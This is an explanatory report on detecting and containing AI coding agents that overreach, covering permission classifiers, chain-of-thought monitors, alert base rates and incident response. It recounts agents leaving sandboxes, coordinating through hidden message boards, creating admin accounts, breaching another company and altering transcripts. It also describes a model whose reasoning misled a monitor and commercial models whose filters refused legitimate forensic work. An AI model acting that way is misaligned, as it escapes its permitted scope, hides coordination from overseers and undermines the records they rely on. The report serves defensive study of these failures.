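The checker is usually another language model. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count an action as authorised only if the task permits every target it names. A command that deletes ten files is therefore not authorised if only nine of them belong to the agent's user.

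The fourth step depends on the first, and people leave much of the scope unsaid. In one of the tasks that Yang and colleagues used, a user asks for the deletion of old experiment files linked to a range of tickets, which are numbered work requests. The agent proposes to delete files that belong to somebody else. The user never said whose files the agent may delete, so the request alone doesn't settle the matter:

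| File the agent wants to delete | Original request | Request limited to the user's own files |
|---|---|---|
| The user's, within the ticket range | Allow | Allow |
| A colleague's, within the ticket range | Unclear | Block |
| Anyone's, outside the ticket range | Block | Block |
| Within the range, owner unknown | Unclear | Find out the owner, or ask |

The checker in this example approved the deletion of the colleague's files. It blocked the same call once the request included the restriction.

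The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents left a larger gap, because they named no systems in scope and only described the environment, incorrectly, as having no internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, even though the description "You do not have internet access" would be false.

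### The effect of stating the scope

Yang and colleagues tested the checkers in the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Qwen Code (Alibaba). They used 128 software operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous scope, from the benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They recorded the actions the agents attempted, then gave them to the checkers again with one added statement of scope.

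| Agent | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers could hardly distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. In the first runs, Codex blocked 10% of authorised actions and only 7% of out-of-scope ones.

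More capable checkers didn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues replaced each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company, misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell sharply for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts in the checker's second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's checker also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23 with the original model. The main problem was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke was not in the request or in anything the agent had read.

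Even once the scope was clear, checkers made some mistakes because they lacked information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker given only the command can't determine whose job it is. In a version of the test that used ten model settings, checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations even with the scope stated. When they also had the results of the agent's earlier commands, they missed 4%.

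Codex made a different kind of mistake. It rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one test it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. That is a reasonable way to avoid accidents, but it works poorly for catching overreach early, because an action such as leaving a note on a package server is also small and reversible.

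Stating the scope may help the agent even more than the checker. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect. Claude Code never overreached in scenarios whose prompt stated what the user had agreed to, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios after the researchers deleted that passage.

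These are the best results that a scope statement could give, because Yang and colleagues derived theirs from the benchmark's answer key and so left nothing out. A person writing a request has no such key. The tasks were also ordinary software chores, and in longer runs a scope statement can lose its effect, as Anthropic's reminder did with Mythos 5.

### An action classifier in everyday use

Claude Code's "auto mode" is the best documented scope check in wide use. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit the current project without a check, since users can review and undo those edits. A classifier checks most other actions, including running commands, making web requests and starting other agents.

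The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, but reasons before it decides. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, looks for exceptions and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The rules forbid, for example, searching for other access tokens after a service has rejected the agent's own, which is a common first step in lateral movement.

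The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its calls. This design would suit a case like the OpenAI message board, where an agent might treat an assignment it received as an instruction. The classifier would not receive the assignment, so it would compare the agent's actions only with the user's request.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions that employees had rejected or reviewers had flagged afterwards.

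| | False alarms | Missed overreach |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage exists because agents take so many actions. In a run of 1,900 actions, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% would produce about 160 wrong blocks, and a rate of 0.4% would produce about 8. Even at the lower rate, if one action in 1,000 overreached (an invented figure), only about 17% of blocks would be correct. That would be poor for alerts that a person has to read, but a wrongly blocked agent can usually find another way to do its job.

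The 17% miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

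Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions when requests were ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. An action in Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, might be wrong only because a file belonged to somebody else. The checker seems much better at recognising danger than at recognising scope, so Yang and colleagues' figure is probably the better guide to overreach that does no obvious damage.

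In one of Anthropic's internal cases, the classifier did well at both. An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to create a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected that the role went far beyond the request. A log of permissions might have shown only an administrator's tool creating a role.

### When the checker asks a person

When the scope is unclear, asking the user helps only if they read the question. The 1,053 testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. As they got tired of being asked, the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on a stranger's code in a test environment, which may have made them careless, but Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts.

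A checker that often asks the user what to do leaves many of the decisions to them. *NEXUS* (2026) presents a checker that can allow a plan, block it, ask the user about it or propose a revision. In a test on 200 difficult cases, the checker should have blocked 71 plans, but it blocked 30, asked the user about 35 and let 6 through. It also asked about 13 of the 35 plans that it should have allowed.

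Some evidence does favor agents that stop to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues compared four products and found overreach in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which does this, and in 5.4% to 27.7% with the other three. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. An agent that has to stop can't do further damage while it waits, even if the person who eventually answers isn't paying much attention. But thousands of agents in an overnight test have nobody to ask, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens when a question goes unanswered, and blocking the action is the sensible default.

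### Testing monitors on the July incidents

After the incidents, both companies checked whether safeguards that had not been in place would have caught them. Anthropic tested three kinds on the transcripts of its first three cases: its cyber classifiers, which are filters against hacking; auto mode; and an offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts afterwards, including the reasoning, and flags sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour.

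| Model in the incident | Cyber classifiers | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Flagged without the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | 66% | About 1% | About 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | 55% | About 50% | Not published |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Some, share not published | None |

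The cyber classifiers have a perfect record here, but that is little evidence that they can detect overreach. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), apparently because the prompt described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic showed them only the actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They would have stopped an agent that stayed within scope just as quickly, so Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests. They would have much less to react to if an agent overreached while filling in a spreadsheet.

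Auto mode's result is more relevant because auto mode is meant to judge what the user wanted. It would have interrupted two of the three incidents. In limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode mostly missed the internal research model because the run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Auto mode also stops and turns to a person after 20 blocks in a session. At a block rate of 7%, an agent would reach that limit after about 290 actions, so auto mode might have interrupted a long run even here, though late.

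OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran the reviewing model from Codex on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

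A day's warning would have been valuable, but it might have come too late to keep the agents inside OpenAI's network. They reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before they obtained files from a Hugging Face worker. OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have triggered the page or how often the monitor raises false alarms.

#### The effect of hindsight

These tests all benefit from hindsight. OpenAI revised and greatly expanded its monitoring after the attack, so it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Anthropic also had hindsight when it built a newer set of monitors to block attempts to leave a sandbox. It reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. A monitor that detects last July's agents may not detect the next group, which could communicate through a different service and describe it in different words. Anthropic's results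 for auto mode and the cyber classifiers are better evidence because it had designed both for other purposes.

A test on known incidents also includes no ordinary runs, so a monitor that flagged every transcript in the company would pass it. Judging OpenAI's claim would require knowing how many other alerts the team would have received that week and whether this one would have stood out.

Replaying a transcript also keeps the agent's later choices fixed, whereas a real agent does something else when blocked. If nobody blocks it, it carries on however many alerts it triggers. An internal team at OpenAI noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May, and the alert followed in June. Neither warning led OpenAI to stop its hacking evaluations, so a page in July might not have done so either.

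Keeping some test cases secret can reduce the advantage of hindsight. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding transcripts and showed Anthropic some that auto mode had missed. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new cases, though Apollo's attacks were more malicious than ordinary overreach.

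### Reading the agent's reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is a model that reads an agent's written reasoning along with its actions and flags misconduct. OpenAI has used one on its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia describes a version built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model that compares each session with what the user wanted and with the company's security rules, then sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of a session's end.

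That is quick for an office task but could be too slow for a run that lasts a day or more, as some of Anthropic's did. A monitor has to read such runs while they are still going. Coverage was also a problem in July, because OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on coding agents and much less on research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation of its leading models.

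OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and final answers. The July agents often wrote that they were outside their task, which a list of their commands would not show. In the case of Anthropic's internal research model, an offline monitor flagged the incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The monitor found nothing when it was given the actions alone.

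With Mythos 5, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The model kept writing that the internet was a simulation, and the monitor accepted the claim, the same mistake Anthropic's staff had made in July. Once Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions instead of 1%.

Auto mode leaves out the agent's reasoning because Anthropic worried that an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its calls, and the classifier did worse on overreach. It missed the least when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Seemingly in conflict with this, Yang and colleagues found that the results of earlier commands help, though those results reduced misses overall only when the request stated the scope. Perhaps the extra text distracts a checker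 that has no clear rule.

An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents. It would also cost more and raise more false alarms, at worst at the sum of the two runs' rates.

It is still uncertain how far anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this limitation as reassuring, since a model that can't easily shape its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead. But reasoning can mislead even when the model has no plan to deceive. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told its answer was a private note.

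If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write something harmless without changing how it acts. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or punishing reasoning but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. The company has since added technical safeguards, and it adapted the new monitor in its training environments so that models would not learn to evade it.

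### Checking the transcript

Every method in this section relies on a record of what the agent did, but agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Operators should therefore check transcripts against independent telemetry from systems that the agent cannot change, such as a network gateway or a cloud provider's audit log.

If each run has its own identity, a program can do much of this work by matching each request in the gateway's log to a tool call that could have caused it. Reviewers should look first at requests with no matching tool call, because something left the sandbox that the transcript doesn't account for. A tool call with no matching request often has an ordinary explanation, such as a command that failed before it reached the network. The matching can only be approximate, since a single command to install a package may cause hundreds of requests,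 so it makes sense to compare destinations and amounts of data as well.

The independent record of an agent's actions has to be kept where agents can't alter it. OpenAI's package registry could have provided a useful log of what each agent requested, but once agents had administrator rights there, nobody could assume the log was complete. Sending a copy of each entry to another system immediately would have been safer.

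A single log rarely covers everything an agent can do. Qu and colleagues kept two logs of their coding agents' actions, because a log of commands alone would have missed files read or edited with the agents' built-in tools, which don't go through the command line. They also compared the files before and after each run, which can reveal a change even if neither log shows what caused it.

A search may also leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but it missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. A gateway log could have identified the runs with an open connection much more directly, but the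 tests had taken place in a partner's environment.

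## From alert to containment

A detector only produces alerts. Somebody then has to work out which alerts matter, tell the people who can act, and stop the agents before they reach another system.

### Why most alerts are false

Agents rarely overreach in the millions of actions they take, and rare events are hard to detect without many false alarms. Stefan Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of events that belong to an intrusion. In Axelsson's example, a small network records a million events a day, and intruders cause 20 of them. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct.

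The argument follows from Bayes' rule, which is also behind the formula for precision in the discussion of baselines. The fallacy is to look only at how accurate the detector is and forget the base rate. Writing the rule with odds makes this easier to see:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The table applies the rule to two invented cases. One detector checks each action separately, and the other checks whole runs.

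| | Checking actions | Checking runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Number that overreach | 20 | 400 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 19 | 380 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | 96 |
| Precision | About 2% | About 80% |

The odds that an action is overreach start at 1 to 50,000. An alert about an action multiplies them by 950, which raises them to only about 1 to 53. For a run, the odds start at 1 to 24, so an alert that multiplies them by just 95 raises them to about 4 to 1. The run detector is therefore far more useful to the person reading the alerts, even though its false-alarm rate is ten times higher.

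A share of 4% is high for ordinary work but plausible for an incident like July's. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so about 1% to 6% took part.

### Actions, runs and evaluations

An operator can't turn the first detector into the second by flagging every run that contains a flagged action. If a harmless run has 1,000 actions, and each has a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, the chance that the run raises at least one is

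1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The operator could require several alerts instead. A harmless run of this length raises one false alert on average, and only about 0.4% of such runs would raise five or more. A run with 20 overreaching actions would raise about 19 correct alerts, well over five. The 0.4% figure assumes that false alerts are independent. In practice, a harmless task that looks suspicious at one step often looks suspicious at many, so the real figure would be higher.

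Requiring five alerts also delays the response, and an agent whose only overreach is leaving one note on a package registry would probably never trigger that many. It therefore makes sense to act on a single alert when it reports an action that would give an agent control of another system, and to add up alerts about less serious actions.

When thousands of similar runs belong to one evaluation, the evaluation may be the best unit to contain. Responders then make one decision instead of thousands, although stopping the evaluation also stops the runs that stayed in scope.

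The base rate of incidents can be very low, as Anthropic found when it searched for its own. Its first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude found four serious incidents among those.

The first scan raised the odds that a transcript belonged to an incident about 50-fold, but incidents were still very rare among the flagged transcripts. The four incidents took place in seven runs, so if each run had one transcript, about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to an incident. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the transcripts it read, people would have had more than 9,000 to check. METR's much closer study of about 1,300 transcripts and the July message board used roughly $400,000 of model credits, so nobody can study millions of transcripts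 that closely.

A search like Anthropic's suits an investigation that can take weeks. The first scan would be useless as a live alarm. The smaller search had a much better base rate but left out one of the four incidents, so an operator can't concentrate only on the runs that look most likely to go wrong.

### The warnings at both companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face both had correct warnings before the attack ended. The table shows what each company did with them. Judging means deciding how serious a warning is, escalating means getting it to people who can act, and linking means combining it with other warnings.

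| Date | Warning | What the company did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Left the registry available to agents | Escalating |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool reported a port sweep | Traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and let the run continue | Judging |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the registry had stopped working | Replaced the registry and restarted its hacking tests two days later | Linking |
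| 11–13 July | Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals | Cut off the agents on 13 July | Escalating |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual identity requests from the registry | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours | Speed of response |

The observation in May came early enough that it could have prevented almost everything that followed. According to Willison's (2026) summary of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI started training its highly persistent model on 11 June. The model had access to the same registry and to the messages that earlier models had left there.

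The responders who investigated the port sweep in June correctly identified the message board but let the run continue. They also had a good chance to find out how far the agents had got, because the agents had created two administrator accounts on the registry the evening before. Responders did not find evidence of an unauthorised account until 5 July.

By then the agents had overloaded the server, and the investigation was much more thorough. OpenAI found the account, the plugins that could run commands, and other configuration changes, and it kept a copy of the registry's storage. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or the importance of the agents' communication. One team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June, but neither group had got that information to the leaders.

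After the tests restarted, detection became the larger problem. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between 7 and 19 July, although agents built a second message board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face during that time. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible.

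The two companies linked their incidents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored at an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. It had also found the address of OpenAI's registry and the same outside storage account. Neither company could have established all this from its own logs, which is a good reason to share such details early, even when incidents seem unrelated.

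Alerts that nobody acts on are an old problem in security. In the data breach at the American retailer Target, for example, security software raised alerts in advance but the company failed to act on them. Agents make the problem worse partly because they work at all hours. All three of OpenAI's automated alerts came at a weekend, the last at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. The agents also did most of their work at Hugging Face on a Saturday and Sunday. The timing may be a coincidence, but an organisation that leaves agents running over a weekend needs somebody available to stop them.

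#### Hugging Face's two accounts

Hugging Face seems to have given two incompatible accounts of how it detected the intrusion. In the first, it said that it uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise, and that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". The second, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more critical. According to noze's summary, several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved and were not correlated while the attack was running.

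Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives a third version, in which the software correlated the signals but did not alert the staff on call. This version can reconcile the other two. The software probably linked the signals but gave the result too low a priority to page anyone. If so, the first account is right that correlation led to the discovery, and the second is right that nobody had the full picture in time.

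Hugging Face's fix fits this explanation. The company changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". If its tools had detected nothing, it would have needed new detectors first. This is still only an inference, because noze and Tech Trenches, which both summarise the second account, disagree about what the software did.

### Linking weak alerts

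Alert correlation combines alerts that concern the same machine, account or activity. Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* gives an example based on the July attack. Four separate alerts might report unusual exploration of a cluster, suspicious use of privileges, a new device on the company's private network and unusual activity in a cloud account. Vectra AI sells detection software, but the example doesn't depend on its product.

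By Bayes' rule, four such alerts can make an intrusion more likely than not. Suppose the odds of an intrusion are 1 to 100,000 before any alert, and each kind of alert is 20 times as likely during an intrusion as on an ordinary day. One alert raises the odds to 1 to 5,000, which hardly justifies waking anyone. Four multiply the odds by 20⁴, or 160,000, raising them to 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%.

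Multiplying in this way works only if the alerts are independent on ordinary days. A maintenance job might add a device to the network, explore the cluster and use a powerful account, triggering all four alerts for one harmless reason. Multiplying would then greatly exaggerate the evidence. Analysts need records of which alerts usually occur together, for the organisation's own agents as well as its staff.

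Deciding which alerts belong together is also harder when the intruder is a group of agents. A tool that groups alerts by run splits the July attack into hundreds of small cases, because the agents took credentials and results from one another. Grouping alerts by credential instead mixes harmless runs with harmful ones wherever many runs share one.

At OpenAI, the registry would have been the most useful thing to group incidents by, because the observation in May, the investigation in June and the outage in July all involved it. With a simple list of incidents for each shared service, responders could have seen in June that agents had already used the registry to reach the internet.

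### How fast the agents were

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before the victim notices. The median was 11 days in 2024, according to *M-Trends 2025* from Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

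Measured by breakout time, the agents at Hugging Face were rather slow. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to full control of machines in the cluster. Counting from the first command that OpenAI confirmed on a worker, it took 3 hours and 46 minutes. Both figures are several times the average breakout time for criminal intruders.

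The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because many criminals log in with a stolen password and find the next machine open to the same account, while the agents started in a container and had to work out how to leave it. Once they had the right credential, they entered two clusters within a second. Averages for human intruders are therefore a poor guide to how much time a defender will have after an agent finds something useful.

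Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly by the usual standard. About 58 hours passed between the first theft of a worker's files and the last action the company recovered. OpenAI took much longer. When the 19 July alert arrived, its agents had been reaching the internet through the rebuilt registry for eleven and a half days, about the median dwell time for human intruders. The first note on the old registry was nearly ten weeks old by then.

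A fast response mattered most after that alert, which arrived at 12:03. At 14:43, agents were reading secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine in the cluster, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account on the registry. Staff began stopping runs at 17:37. The alert came late for the Hugging Face attack, but a fast response could still have prevented much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems.

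### Containing a group of agents

Containment means preventing an intruder from doing more damage, even before anyone fully understands what has happened. Disconnecting a single compromised laptop can be enough. With a group of agents, responders have to stop many runs, cancel the credentials those runs have shared, cut their network connections and clear the places where they left things for one another.

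Stopping a single run achieves little when hundreds of others have the same notes and credentials. Responders therefore need to stop runs by type, such as all runs of one evaluation or one model. OpenAI first stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it shut down another version after finding it still in light use. It is now building tools that can stop work across the company by workload, agent or evaluation, which depend on a complete list of what is running.

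Credentials are hard to revoke if nobody knows which ones the agents took. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of the data they sent out of Hugging Face. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators found by reproducing the agents' encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the ordinary search, most of the stolen ones would have kept working. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which is sensible whenever the list of stolen ones may be incomplete.

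Some credentials can outlast a clean-up even if responders know about them. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's rebuilt registry to issue access tokens valid for a year. These gave no administrator rights, but a year was too long for responders to wait for them to expire. A stolen signing key is worse because it still works after responders cancel every old token.

Cutting network connections can stop agents from using credentials that defenders haven't found, provided the agents can't use them from somewhere else. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers. It also cut them off from the registry, which it later removed from that environment. These measures could not have stopped the programs that agents had left running on Hugging Face's machines a week earlier. When agents have moved into another organisation, each organisation has to clean up its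 own systems.

Responders should deal with shared stores last, but these are easy to forget. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 registry repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Responders should copy such material before deleting it, because it may be the only record of which credentials the agents exchanged.

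It seems safest to stop the runs and cut their connections before replacing credentials. If agents are still running when one credential stops working, they are likely to look for another, and the refusal may tip them off about which credentials the defenders have found.

#### Working out what to clean

Hugging Face used AI for the investigation because reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. noze reports that the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and that their filters did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

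If a model's filter can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, it may delay the investigator more, since the attacker may be using a model without filters, as OpenAI's agents were. A defender therefore needs to choose and test a model for investigating incidents before one occurs.

Even after reconstructing the agents' actions, responders may not be able to tell which files are dangerous. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not distinguish scattered benchmark code from real malicious tools. Other checks were more precise. According to noze, Hugging Face compared its published software with the expected digital fingerprints and found no changes, and used network records to rule out a bulk copy of an internal database that the agents had read.

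### Why the message board came back

OpenAI's first clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, was a reasonable response to a break-in on one server. It failed because the agents still had other routes and the same reason to look for them.

| What OpenAI removed or blocked | What remained | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| The old messages | Folders that anyone could create without logging in | Wrote new messages in folder names |
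| The flaw that had given them administrator rights | Other unknown flaws in the same software | Took over the registry again on 13 July |
| Some kinds of request through the registry | The registry's connection to the internet | Reached a public website on 8 July |

The repair may have looked successful, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new registry failed about twelve hours after it came online on 6 July. Agents found a way through about 35 hours later. A few failed attempts show that the old method no longer works, but it is much harder to show that no other method exists.

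None of the repairs addressed the cause. OpenAI restarted a test in which many tasks had no known solution, using a model that had learned to look for improvised channels. A human intruder who loses access has to decide whether it is worth coming back, but here OpenAI itself brought the intruders back by launching tens of thousands of new agents with the same tasks.

Switching off ExploitGym alone would not have been enough either, because the open registry would have remained a risk. The agent that left the first note in May was looking for a missing protein database file, not taking a hacking test. On 20 July, OpenAI switched off the evaluation and cut off access to the registry.

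Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make two checks before a test begins. The tester has the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester also confirms that the challenge can be solved. The same checks would make sense before restarting a test after an incident. A determined escape attempt by the model is much better evidence that the sandbox is secure than three failed requests, though a model may still find a way out during a run of many hours that it missed in a shorter trial.

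### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents' reasoning are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. The safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

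A rule like this would have helped a great deal on 19 July. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets in the cloud store. The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The port sweep was real, but staff might have called the alert a false alarm because the company's own test had caused it. The rule needs to count an alert as a false alarm only if the activity didn't happen or was within the agents' scope, even when staff recognise the source.

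People also dismiss correct warnings when they are used to false ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected automated flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's requirement of conclusive evidence could have a similar effect, provided the teams don't lower their standard after a month of being paged needlessly.

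Thirty minutes is too long for the fastest steps. On 26 June, agents had two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of exploiting the registry's flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, its newer monitor acts earlier. When it detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But this stops work before anybody has checked whether the alert is correct.

#### What a pause costs

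Whether to pause depends on the quality of the alert and on what is at stake. If *p* is the probability that an alert is correct, *D* is the damage that a pause would prevent and *C* is the cost of pausing needlessly, then a pause is worthwhile when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*

For the alerts about individual actions in the first calculation, where *p* is about 2%, the damage must be more than 50 times the harm from a needless pause to justify pausing. For the alerts about runs, where *p* is about 80%, it only has to be more than a quarter of that harm.

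Even an unreliable alert can therefore justify pausing one run, if the operator can save the agent's work and resume it later. The same alert would rarely justify halting every run of an evaluation. Operators could pause the flagged run immediately, but stop the whole evaluation only if the agent had gained control of another system or several runs had raised similar alerts. They would also have to limit how often they pause runs, because if any flagged action triggered a pause, the detector in the first calculation would interrupt about 63% of harmless runs with 1,000 actions.

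Stopping late can disrupt much more work than stopping early. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with the models derived from it. Stopping one evaluation on 27 June would have been far less disruptive, although the staff on call that Saturday could not have known how much would have to be stopped later.
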